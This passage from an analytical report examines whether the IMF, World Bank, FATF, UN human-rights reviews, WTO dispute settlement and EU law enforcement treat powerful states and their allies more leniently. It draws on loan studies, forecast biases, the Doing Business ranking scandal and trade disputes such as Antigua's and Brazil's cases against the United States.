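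Both results held in each half of the period and in Africa, but only the inflation result held in Latin America. After 1995, friends that failed to devalue also lost some money, though less than others did. The pattern disappeared in years when a country had no adjustment loan and the Bank was paying only for projects such as roads. This is good evidence that the pattern came from how the Bank enforced policy conditions, since a general reluctance to pay unfriendly governments should have affected project money too.

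However, 87% of the observations are of friends, which leaves about 140 observations of other countries for comparison, each covering one country in one year. The result could therefore mean that the Bank was lax with nearly everyone and unusually strict with a small group that resisted Washington on important votes. Either way, it treated similar economic performance unequally, but on this reading a country would need no special favour to escape punishment. Kilby also acknowledges that friends may have had easier targets, though he doubts that this could explain the whole difference.

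These studies describe lending up to 2005, and the rules have changed since. In 2009 the IMF stopped using structural reforms as performance criteria, so a delayed banking law no longer halts payments automatically. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, by Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, reports that the IMF is now reviewing how it designs programmes and sets conditions, for the first time since 2018.

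### When a permanent member borrows

Most borrowers in these studies had, at best, the protection of a powerful state, but Russia was itself a permanent member of the Security Council. Its loans and two earlier loans to Britain show how the IMF treated powerful states that needed money.

| Borrower | Position of the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | Opposed a loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt | No money during the fighting, then a large loan on light terms |
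| Britain, 1976 | Wanted Britain to accept IMF conditions | A large loan in return for spending cuts |
| Russia, 1992 to 1998 | Wanted the government to survive | Repeated loans despite repeated breaches |
| Russia, late 1999 | Relations had deteriorated | Payments stopped after the first instalment |

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution in the Security Council that called on Israel to withdraw. The invasion also set off a run on the pound, and Britain needed dollars. The United States said it would not support British use of IMF money until Britain agreed to pull out. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the IMF approved $561 million for immediate use and a further $739 million on call, with few demands on British economic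 policy.

Britain had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and was the IMF's second-largest shareholder. Neither helped it while the United States, the largest shareholder, objected, even though the United States had far less than half of the votes. France had arranged its own credit line in mid-October, before the Suez invasion, so it escaped the same pressure. The episode shows that a permanent member could lose access to IMF money over its foreign policy and regain it on easy terms by changing course. Britain had not broken a loan condition, since it had no IMF programme to violate.

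In 1976 Britain was on good terms with Washington, but the pound was falling and the government was borrowing heavily. A group of central banks had lent it $5.3 billion in June, and the United States had insisted on repayment within six months, which left Britain few options besides the IMF. In September it asked the IMF for $3.9 billion, the largest request the organisation had received. The prime minister, James Callaghan, asked the American president and the German chancellor to help Britain get easier terms. They were sympathetic, but the US Treasury wanted Britain to accept the IMF's discipline. After weeks of argument, the British cabinet agreed to cut planned spending by £1 billion in the first year and £1.5 billion in the second.

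The cuts were smaller than the IMF's team had first sought, so Britain had some bargaining power. It is impossible to tell from this case whether a country without a permanent seat would have got the same reduction. But Britain still had to accept a demanding programme when American officials thought it needed one, despite its seat and a close alliance.

Russia got much gentler treatment for most of the 1990s. The IMF agreed seven loans or renewals with Russia between 1992 and 1999, and Stone's *Lending Credibility* describes continual American efforts to shield the country from the IMF's conditions. The United States wanted democracy and a market economy to take hold there, and feared that a harsh programme would bring down the government. In early 1996, a few months before Boris Yeltsin faced re-election, the IMF agreed to lend about $10 billion. It held back some instalments over poor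 tax collection but soon resumed payments.

In August 1998, a month after the IMF had approved another large loan, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on much of its domestic debt. The IMF suspended the loan programme. In July 1999 it agreed a smaller loan of $4.5 billion, but paid only the first instalment. The official reason for withholding the rest was that reforms were unfinished, but by that autumn Western governments were also criticising Russia's new war in Chechnya and investigating suspicious transfers of Russian money through New York.

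Russia had a permanent seat throughout, so the seat cannot explain why the IMF went from lenient to strict. A change in American attitudes could explain the shift. But the IMF approved the 1999 loan just after the war over Kosovo, when relations between the United States and Russia were already poor, and the money went to repay Russia's earlier debts to the IMF. This suggests that the IMF also wanted to avoid a default on its own loans.

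These cases suggest that a borrower needs the goodwill of the largest shareholder and that a Council seat does not replace it. However, there are few of them, and Russia's size and nuclear weapons help explain both its seat and American concern for its stability. The cases also do not show how the largest shareholder itself would be treated as a borrower. The United States drew $3 billion from the IMF in 1978, but it drew on its reserve tranche, the portion of its own contribution that any member can withdraw without conditions.

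### Whether leniency does harm

Leniency may weaken the borrower it is meant to help. Stone argues that American protection slowed Russian reform and prolonged its economic decline, whereas the IMF had more influence in countries it could credibly threaten. Favoured countries broke their commitments more often, which supports his argument. But Russia also had much harder problems than most of its neighbours, so we can't tell from its decline how much damage the leniency did.

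Investors' reactions are another measure of the harm. *Mixed Signals* (Chapman, Fang and colleagues, 2015) examined how interest rates on government bonds responded to IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. A loan can reassure investors by supplying cash and committing the government to reform. It can also alarm them, because a government that accepts the IMF's terms may know its finances are worse than they look. If investors expect weak enforcement, they will also trust the promised reforms less.

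Chapman and colleagues found that IMF lending reduced market confidence when the borrower was politically or economically important to the United States. These countries got larger loans with easier conditions, but investors demanded higher interest in response. More recently, Oriola and Saadaoui (2026) found weak evidence of the opposite when they studied how currencies reacted to IMF and Asian Development Bank loan approvals for elected members of the Security Council. The currencies of members aligned with the United States reacted somewhat better to IMF loans, perhaps because investors expected the United States, as the IMF's largest shareholder, to support those members. The currencies of members aligned with Russia reacted worse. Both results were only marginally robust, and currency markets may respond to different risks than bond markets do.

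Favouritism could also lead the World Bank to fund worse projects. In *The Costs of Favoritism* (2013), Dreher, Klasen, Vreeland and colleagues examined the ratings that the Bank's evaluators gave to completed projects. They compared projects approved while a government sat on the Security Council with other projects. On average, the Council members' projects were no more likely to be rated poorly. The same was true of projects for governments that held a seat on the Bank's own Executive Board.

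The result was different for financially vulnerable Council members. If a member had high short-term debt when the Bank approved a project, the project was more likely to be rated poorly later. One possible reason is that a stable government already has useful projects waiting, and political favour only brings one forward. A government in financial trouble may need money too urgently to prepare a good project, or may lack the funds to finish it.

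The average result fits poorly with the model by Malis and colleagues, which predicts that projects backed by the leading state will do less for development. The extra projects may be too few to lower the average, or the Bank may give Council members more money without lowering its standards. The evaluators may also have been more lenient toward politically important governments, in which case the ratings would understate the harm.

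### Innocent reasons for not punishing

The IMF's main shareholders may know that a close ally's lapse is temporary and tell the Fund, which would then have good reason to forgive it. Borrowers forgiven on this basis should go on to keep their commitments. In Africa, however, recipients of large amounts of American aid went off track again sooner, which is evidence against this explanation in their case. The evidence is less clear for countries tied to France and Britain, which broke their programmes about as often as others. Close ties also do not guarantee good information. According to Chapman and colleagues, Mexico in 1994, South Korea in 1997 and Russia in 1998 all concealed losses of reserves, although the United States was closely involved with all three.

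The IMF may keep lending to a country that breaks its commitments because it fears that a default would spread to others. This explanation is more plausible for large economies. It cannot explain much in Africa, where most economies are too small to threaten world finance and the size of a borrower's quota had no effect. It remains a serious explanation for Russia in 1998, and it also fits the shorter suspensions of large post-communist countries. In such cases favouritism and caution are hard to separate, because the United States has its own reasons to fear a crisis in a large economy.

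The IMF might also forgive allies because they are more likely to repay, perhaps with help from their patrons. Stone thinks the risk of default has little influence on the IMF, which does not have to make a profit and can call on the world's central banks. Kilby compares each country with itself over time, so a lasting reputation for paying debts cannot explain his results. However, a government could become more likely to repay in the same years that it moved closer to Washington, and neither Stone nor Kilby measures that directly.

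Lenders sometimes pay weak borrowers so that they can keep up payments on old loans, a practice known as defensive lending. This would produce lax enforcement without any pressure from a powerful state, as may have happened with Russia in 1999. But it would explain Kilby's results only if the friends of the United States were also the countries whose debts most worried the Bank, and he does not test this. He does test whether compassion explains the pattern, and finds that conflict, natural disasters and low income made little difference to how much of its promised money the Bank paid out.

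## Whether reviews and ratings favour powerful states

Penalties depend on what reviewers report, so studies of penalties will miss any leniency in the reviews. If a reviewer concludes that a country's banks are sound, for example, there is no failing to penalise. The IAEA can find little in nuclear-weapon states because it inspects so few sites there, but reviewers with full access can also soften their reports.

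Softened findings are hard to detect because outsiders seldom know what an honest reviewer would have concluded. Economic forecasts are an exception, since anyone can compare them with what happened.

### IMF forecasts for friends of the United States

The IMF monitors the economies of all its members, including those that never borrow, in a process it calls surveillance. Unlike lending, surveillance therefore shows how the IMF treats the United States itself. Surveillance includes forecasts, which begin with a statistical model that staff then adjust using their judgement.

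Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, compared IMF forecasts with outcomes in up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They used each autumn's forecast for the following year, because staff have more discretion over longer forecasts. On average, the IMF underestimated inflation in rich countries by 0.24 percentage points, about a tenth of the actual rate, and underestimated growth in other countries by 0.36 points. Its growth forecasts for rich countries and its inflation forecasts for the rest showed no average bias.

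They then tested whether the errors depended on politics. Let *V* be the share of UN General Assembly votes in which a country sided with the United States, with abstentions counting as half. In one of their main estimates, a full year of approaching elections changed the error in the inflation forecast by this many percentage points:

*effect of an election* ≈ 5.8 − 11.1*V*

The formula gives an inflation forecast about 3.5 points higher before an election for Kenya, with a *V* of 0.21, and about 0.2 points lower for France, with a *V* of 0.54. Dreher and colleagues conclude that friends of the United States got flattering forecasts when their governments most needed them. But the formula lowers the forecast only when *V* exceeds about 0.52, so the estimates are stronger evidence that countries that opposed Washington got unflattering forecasts. A few very large errors may also have influenced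 the result. The IMF overestimated Argentine inflation by 34.6 points in one year and underestimated Romania's by 28.9 in another.

The evidence on growth is weaker. Countries that voted with the United States generally got more optimistic growth forecasts, but the relationship reversed under one method when the sample included only countries with good credit ratings. An elected seat on the Security Council was associated with fewer loan conditions, but neither a seat nor the size of a country's economy had a consistent effect on either forecast.

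Some of the bias may have had causes other than favouritism towards powerful states. The IMF also gave lower inflation forecasts to countries with fixed exchange rates, perhaps to avoid starting a run on their currencies. By one method of analysis, it did the same for countries that owed it a lot of money. Large economies give the IMF a full set of their own projections, while the smallest supply only a few updates. An optimistic finance ministry could therefore influence the forecast even if nobody at the IMF wanted to please it.

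### Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the Fund's surveillance from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). It found that IMF staff largely endorsed financial policy in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the crisis began. Staff even encouraged Germany and Canada to make their more cautious banks as innovative and profitable as American and British ones.

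The IMF often gave blunter warnings to smaller countries with similar weaknesses. Its staff told Ireland that its overheated property market could endanger its banks, but did not discuss this danger with the United Kingdom, although the same unit covered both countries. In 2001 the IMF began regular checks for countries at risk of a crisis, but included only emerging markets. Some senior staff and Board members proposed adding advanced economies in 2003 and 2004. Several senior staff later said that telling those governments would have been uncomfortable. The United States also declined repeated requests for a full assessment of its financial sector, which was then voluntary.

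Staff told the evaluators that they could not be frank with the largest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments". They reported no open American pressure to change their messages, though some other large advanced economies pushed them to tone down criticism. In the American case, staff therefore seem to have held back more because they anticipated what the shareholder wanted than because it intervened directly.

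But the IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints, with the possible exception of self-censorship, were not a major cause of the failure. It put more weight on groupthink, particularly the belief that sophisticated financial markets correct themselves. The IMF's treatment of Iceland supports this view. Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's prospects "enviable". Iceland had very little voting power, so fear of a large shareholder can't explain that judgement.

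IMF staff disputed parts of the evaluation. They said that they had mentioned many of the American and British weaknesses but misjudged their importance, and that national supervisors had withheld essential data. Most financial experts had missed the danger too. The evaluators had already pointed out that staff raised the alarm in emerging markets with even less data. Both sides could be partly right, since a shared mistake about financial markets would do the most damage where those markets were largest.

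After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF made financial stability assessments mandatory for countries with systemically important financial sectors, so the United States can no longer decline one without breaking IMF rules.

### The current dispute over evenhandedness

In December 2025 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported on the IMF's advice about taxes and public spending. It found that internal review protected the consistency of the advice, although the topics covered varied so much between countries that some people suspected unequal treatment. The office attributed most of the differences in the depth of advice to the available data, existing research and whether a country had an IMF programme. Internal reviews had become less frequent on average and concentrated on poor or high-risk countries, so advice to a large economy with a low risk rating might be checked less.

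Collyns (2026) argues in *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?* that the IMF has been too gentle with the United States. He objects that IMF staff presented the American shift from renewable energy to fossil fuels as part of an effort to support "greater economic dynamism", without mentioning the harm from cancelling approved investments. He doubts that stronger criticism would change American policy, but thinks that mild criticism weakens the IMF's influence with its other members.

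The energy example may reflect favouritism towards the United States or a change in how the IMF reviews every member. In 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly criticised the IMF for spending too much time on climate change and social issues. If staff now say less about climate policy everywhere, the United States has helped to narrow the review for all members rather than getting an exception. To show that the IMF favours the United States, Collyns would need an example of a smaller country that made similar changes and received harsher criticism.

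The IMF planned to complete a wider review of its surveillance before its October 2026 annual meetings. The review follows criticism from its largest shareholder, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026). In a statement the IMF (2026) published in April, the chair of its ministerial committee listed evenhandedness among the principles that surveillance should follow.

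### Altered data in the World Bank's business rankings

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, concluded that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position.

Chinese officials had long complained about the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In October 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that someone working for the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, complained by email that China was not "coming out OK". Romer says Kim's staff then discussed combining China's data with those of other economies, including Taiwan.

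The investigators alleged that after attempts to add Hong Kong's data failed, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, became directly involved. According to press accounts quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, the changes eventually covered three indicators, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. The published report put China back in 78th place. Georgieva and others were trying to win Chinese support for an increase in the Bank's funding at the time, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*.

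According to Devex, the investigators wrote that Kim's office had acted "presumably at the direction" of Kim. Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by 2021, rejected the findings about her. In October 2021 the IMF's Executive Board said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and she kept her post.

Irregularities also affected three countries in the 2020 edition. The Bank published these corrections:

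| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

Saudi Arabia's overall rank barely moved, but the changes let it replace Jordan as the country that had improved most. Azerbaijan lost six places. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the Bank's Board took part in the 2020 changes, so these cases do not show the same pressure from the Bank's leadership.

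China could not outvote the United States at the Bank, but it could make a funding increase harder. The investigation began only after staff reported irregularities, so it does not show how often such cases occurred. Romer had raised a different problem in January 2018, questioning whether changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's ranking. The Center for Global Development considers his concerns well founded. The Bank discontinued *Doing Business* in September 2021.

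### Grades and public lists in anti-money-laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from several countries visit a state, grade its laws against 40 recommendations, and grade its practical results in 11 areas. The members discuss disputed grades and adopt the final report by consensus.

Bad grades can put a country on the FATF's "grey list" of states under increased monitoring, which may discourage foreign banks from doing business there. The FATF asks all countries to take extra precautions with those on its harsher "blacklist". In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country became a candidate for listing if it was graded "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on 20 recommendations, or if its results were low or moderate in nine areas and low in at least two of them. Countries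 could also become candidates in other ways.

| Country and year of evaluation | Recommendations failed, out of 40 | Areas with low or moderate results, out of 11 | Grey-listed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2021 | 20 | 11 | Yes, in 2023 |
| China, 2019 | 18 | 8 | No |
| United States, 2016 | 10 | 3 | No |

The FATF followed its own thresholds in these three cases, but China was only two recommendations and one area short of them. A powerful state that wanted to avoid listing would do better to contest a few grades than to ask for an exception later. China's result doesn't show that it contested grades, since a fair assessment can also end just below a threshold.

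Good relations with the United States do not reliably protect a country from being listed by the FATF. The FATF grey-listed Iceland in 2019 and Turkey in 2021, although both belong to NATO, the American-led military alliance. In February 2026 it added Kuwait, which hosts American troops, and Papua New Guinea (FATF 2026). Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, was on an earlier FATF blacklist from 2000 to 2002, before it joined the FATF.

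After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF barred it from leadership roles, then suspended its membership in February 2023, citing the war. Dawn reported that the FATF had never suspended a member before. Russia's grades, which were fairly good in 2019, had little to do with this treatment. Russia must still pay its dues and keeps its rights in a regional partner body, the Eurasian Group, according to the terms reproduced in Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*.

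Ukraine also wants the FATF to blacklist Russia. Ukraine's finance ministry cites Russia's arms trade with North Korea and its banking links with Iran, which are both on the blacklist. The ministry also accepts that consensus is difficult in such a broad membership, Ukrinform reported. In June 2026 the FATF kept Russia's suspension in place and took no further action, according to ZN.UA.

Russia has therefore received an exceptional penalty but avoided blacklisting, the penalty that would hurt its banks most. Its power may explain this, since a few sympathetic members can prevent consensus. But blacklisting is supposed to follow from weak financial controls, and Ukraine is not a neutral judge of Russia's controls because the two countries are at war. A fairer test could compare Russia with a weaker state that has similar grades and similar dealings with North Korea and Iran.

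The FATF has also given the poorest countries easier terms. Since 2024 it has normally left the least developed countries out of the listing process unless they pose a significant risk, and it has allowed them two years instead of one to fix problems before any listing.

### Friends and rivals in human-rights reviews

In 2006 the UN replaced its Commission on Human Rights with the Human Rights Council. Critics had accused the Commission of singling out some states and ignoring others. The UN also introduced the Universal Periodic Review, in which every member state in turn receives recommendations from other governments. A lottery helped set the order of the reviews.

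*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (Terman and Byun, 2021) used records of these reviews to test whether governments condemn rivals and excuse friends. It found that the bias varied by subject. Governments tended to criticise rivals on sensitive matters that could weaken a regime's hold on power, and to raise safer subjects with friends. On some violations, they were more willing to criticise friends than rivals.

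A rival might ask about political prisoners while an ally asks about school attendance. If each made one recommendation, a simple count would suggest equal treatment. Counts of loan conditions have the same weakness.

Bias in these reviews depends more on friendship between states than on power. A weak state with many friends may face fewer hostile questions than a strong state with many rivals. Allies' criticism can still matter, because governments respond to it more than to rivals' criticism. A powerful protector does not guarantee gentle treatment elsewhere in the Human Rights Council. American vetoes have often shielded Israel in the Security Council, yet Israel is the only country with its own permanent item on the Human Rights Council's agenda.

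Lane (2026) argues that claims about the review's success need qualification because some states have refused to cooperate or have withdrawn. Israel missed its review in January 2013 and returned that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025. The Council rescheduled both reviews and imposed no penalty. It therefore treated the United States, a powerful state, the same as Israel, a protected one, but it had no strong means of compelling either to attend.

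### Who can change an assessment

The four systems give governments different opportunities to influence a finding.

| System | Who writes the assessment | Who can change it | Is the underlying material public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF surveillance | IMF staff, after talks with the government | Senior staff; governments can request limited corrections and deletions | Forecasts and most reports are; staff drafts are not |
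| *Doing Business* | World Bank staff, using answers from local experts | Senior Bank officials could | Scores were; individual experts' answers were not |
| FATF reviews | Assessors from several countries | FATF members, by consensus | Final reports are; much of the evidence is not |
| Universal Periodic Review | Other governments, each making its own recommendations | Each government controls its own; the reviewed state may decline to accept them | Recommendations and replies are |

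Professional staff have less reason than rival governments to use a review for political advantage, but they work for managers who may need a large member's money or goodwill. In the *Doing Business* case, a few people could change a country's rank without outsiders noticing. Many governments must agree to change a FATF grade, which makes secret manipulation harder but lets members bargain over the result.

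The Universal Periodic Review is openly political, and Terman and Byun could measure the bias from its records. Publishing the evidence behind *Doing Business* would have made the changes to China's ranking easier to catch, but it could also have exposed the local experts who supplied it. Evaluators of AI models face a similar conflict when their test results contain trade secrets or dangerous information. A partial remedy is to keep each draft and a record of who asked for changes, and let an independent auditor compare the drafts with the published version. Investigators could reconstruct how China's *Doing Business* rank was changed because the draft that put it 85th had survived.

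## Compliance with trade rulings and European Union rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union (EU) enforce their rules through panels and courts, where Stone's theory predicts less favouritism than in IMF loans. Evidence that powerful states get softer terms even from these panels and courts would greatly strengthen the claim that they get softer terms from international bodies in general.

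### How a WTO dispute runs

A dispute between two WTO members goes through these steps:

1. The complaining government asks for talks. If they fail, usually after 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three trade experts.
2. The accused government can block the first request for a panel but not the second.
3. The panel issues a report. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven members, three of whom hear each case.
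4. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, adopts the final report.
5. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If the loser does not comply, the winner can negotiate compensation or ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators settle any disagreement about the amount.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, a report needed everyone's consent, so the loser could block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* explains that a WTO report is now adopted unless all members agree to reject it. Those members include the winner, so adoption is practically automatic. The United States could veto enforcement of the International Court of Justice's ruling for Nicaragua, but it has no such power over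 a WTO report.

The remedy is weaker than the procedure, because retaliation may not exceed the trade the winner is losing and does not cover losses from before the deadline for compliance. If a tariff is worth 10 a year to the government that imposes it, and the winner cannot retaliate for five years, a government that removes the tariff at that point has gained 50 without facing retaliation. Weak states can exploit this delay as well as strong ones.

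The right to retaliate is worth more to a country that wins a trade dispute if it has a large market. If a small country puts a high tariff on American machinery, its own firms pay more, while the American exporter loses little business. A large importer can cause exporters serious losses and can target products made in politically sensitive districts.

Even a large economy that wins a trade case may wait years for a small award. The EU challenged American duties on Spanish olives in 2019 and won before a panel in 2021. Arbitrators later put the harm at $13.64 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million the EU had claimed, according to the news service TWN.

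### Who wins and who complies

The United States loses WTO disputes about as often as other members do. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* compiles 25 years of disputes and finds that other members sued the United States 154 times, more than they sued the EU and China combined. The US loss rate was 89%, against an average of 92% for all members.

The loss rate is good evidence against a strong pro-American bias among the panels, but it cannot measure favouritism that discourages complaints. Governments tend to pursue cases they expect to win, and a country that depends on American aid or market access may never sue.

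Developing countries have had less success than rich ones in winning concessions through trade complaints. Busch and Reinhardt (2003), in *Developing Countries and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, compared outcomes before and after the WTO opened in 1995. Under the GATT, rich and developing complainants both obtained full concessions in fewer than half of their disputes. Under the WTO, the share rose to about three-quarters for rich complainants but only to about half for developing countries. Much of the difference came from early settlements, which governments are more likely to get if their lawyers can prepare a convincing case quickly.

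The gap may therefore reflect legal capacity as much as fear of retaliation. More developing countries did learn to use the system, and their share of new complaints rose from 25% in its first five years to over 60% in the next five (Nottage 2009). Nottage warns that these figures do not give the full picture. Brazil and India have brought many cases, but Bangladesh was for at least two decades the only least developed country to have brought any.

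Governments that lose trade rulings usually change something. Yildirim (2019), in *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)*, tracked more than 150 legal measures that members enacted in response to adverse rulings between 1995 and 2016. However, new measures do not prove full compliance, because a government can repeal one illegal subsidy and keep another.

The United States has sometimes complied quickly. In March 2002 it imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. By then they had protected American steelmakers for 21 months, and the countries that won the case had no way to recover their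 losses from that period.

Other cases have dragged on for more than twenty years. Japan won a dispute over American duties on hot-rolled steel in 2001, and in December 2025 the United States was still submitting regular progress reports on the parts of the ruling it had not carried out, as USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2025) shows. It had corrected the duties on the products at issue, but the remaining changes required action by Congress. The White House can revise an agency's calculations far more easily than it can get a law through Congress, so some delays stem more from domestic politics than from a decision to defy the WTO.

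The EU is also still waiting for the United States to change a copyright provision that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. A panel ruled against the provision in 2000. In 2003 the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million for three years of harm to European rights holders, but Congress left the provision in place. The EU has an overdue case of its own, on approval of genetically modified crops. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists both cases as agenda items.

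In these long delays, both the respondents and the complainants that won were powerful. To show that power caused the delays, researchers would need to compare them with delays by weaker states that had to make similarly difficult changes.

### Antigua and Brazil against the United States

Two trade disputes won against the United States show how much the winner's market matters. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had an online gambling industry that served American customers, and complained in 2003 that US laws shut its companies out. Brazil complained in 2002 about subsidies to American cotton growers.

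| | Antigua: online gambling | Brazil: cotton subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling on the main complaint | April 2005 | March 2005 |
| Amount the winner sought | $3.4 billion a year | About $3 billion a year |
| Retaliation allowed | $21 million a year | About $830 million for 2010, under a formula that varied from year to year |
| Main source of leverage | Suspending American intellectual property rights | Tariffs on American goods, with some suspension of intellectual property rights |
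| Outcome | No agreed settlement and no opening of the market | Annual payments, then $300 million and changes to export credit guarantees |

The gambling ruling was narrower than the cotton ruling. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals. But an American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally. The arbitrators based the $21 million award on access to the horse-racing market alone, which explains much of the difference between it and Antigua's claim.

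Tariffs would have been almost useless to Antigua, which imports much of what it consumes. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights up to the value of the award. For example, Antigua could have sold American films without paying their owners.

The Dispute Settlement Body gave Antigua permission in January 2013, but more than ten years later Antigua had not used it. American officials had warned that "government-authorized piracy" would harm the chances of a settlement and deter foreign investors. The United States also began withdrawing its original promise to open its gambling market. WTO rules allow this if the member compensates those affected. The United States reached agreements with the EU, Japan and other larger economies, but not with Antigua.

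Brazil was a much larger customer and bought about $26 billion of American goods in 2009. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 products on which it would raise tariffs, and it also prepared to suspend some intellectual property rights. In April, shortly before the tariffs were due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The two governments ended the dispute in 2014, with the United States making a final payment of $300 million.

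Brazil's threat worked, but it did not make the United States comply fully. The United States had repealed one cotton subsidy in 2006 and later changed others. In the meantime, it paid Brazilian farmers so that it could keep subsidising its own farmers.

The two cases do not isolate the effect of market size, because Brazil's award was about forty times as large as Antigua's and a government can compromise more easily on a subsidy than on a gambling law. But Antigua's $21 million was more than 1% of its annual output and a trivial loss for the American economy, so an award of equal value to both sides would not have given Antigua equal bargaining power.

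### Disabling the Appellate Body

The United States could block appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which decides appeals, although it could not block individual rulings. Appointments need a consensus, so one objection is enough. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for a South Korean member. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and by 11 December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a new case. The last member's term ended in November 2020, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments.

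The losing party in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute can still file an appeal that nobody will hear. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. The Congressional Research Service notes that such cases may remain unresolved and that the winning party cannot enforce the panel's ruling through the WTO.

The United States has used this escape itself. In September 2020 a panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The US government called the WTO "completely inadequate" at holding China to account (AFP, *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020). The United States appealed the following month and kept the tariffs.

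The United States did the same in 2026, after a panel ruled on 30 January that its tax credits for clean energy and electric vehicles discriminated against Chinese products. It had argued that the credits protected public morals by promoting action on climate change, but the panel found no proof that they were necessary for that. Because of the appeal, the case will stay unresolved unless the two governments settle or agree to arbitration, according to ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China* (2026).

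On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations members never agreed to, and it had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

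The American complaint has some basis. Kucik found more than 5,000 citations to earlier rulings in the Appellate Body's first 80 reports, although WTO rulings formally bind only the parties to a dispute. The body followed its own precedents 77% of the time and extended them 10%. But a body can develop law beyond what governments intended without being biased against any of them, and the United States' average loss rate does not suggest that it was singled out.

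The United States' blockade left the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body unable to hear cases, so any government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing, as India and Indonesia have done. No panel relaxed a rule for the United States, and the blockade did not formally give it softer terms than other members.

The loss of final WTO rulings harms weak states more than strong ones. China answered American tariffs with its own without waiting for the WTO's permission, but a small country can seldom retaliate effectively. In Stone's terms, a state with a good outside option can bear the consequences of damaging the organisation.

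The EU, China, Brazil and other members have partly repaired the system by joining an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitration. The United States has stayed out, so the arrangement does not cover its disputes. Brazil's latest complaint against the United States is about additional duties of 25% and 12.5%, and on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. Brazil can get the panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can freeze the case by appealing.

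### Power and breaches of European law

The EU has a permanent court, the European Court of Justice (ECJ), whose judgments bind every member. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a breach, it sends the government a formal letter. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a "reasoned opinion", which explains the breach and sets a deadline. It can then take the state to the ECJ. A state that ignores the judgment may face a second case and a fine.

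Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used data on more than 6,300 violations of European law to test explanations for why member states break it. States with more voting power broke the law more often, while small states with efficient administrations had the best records. The size of a state's economy made no clear difference.

In *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) extended this work to cover 1979 to 2012 for the 15 states that belonged to the EU before 2004. The outcome was the number of reasoned opinions each state received per year. Börzel measured a state's power by how often it could turn a losing coalition into a winning one in the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote.

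Suppose three states have 4, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 5. They can join a coalition in six different orders. The largest state supplies the deciding vote in four of these orders, and each of the others does so in one. The largest state therefore has two-thirds of the power with 57% of the votes, while the state with 2 votes has the same power as the state with 1.

In simplified form, Börzel's estimate is:

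ln(*expected reasoned opinions*) = 0.072*V* − 0.040*Q* + other influences

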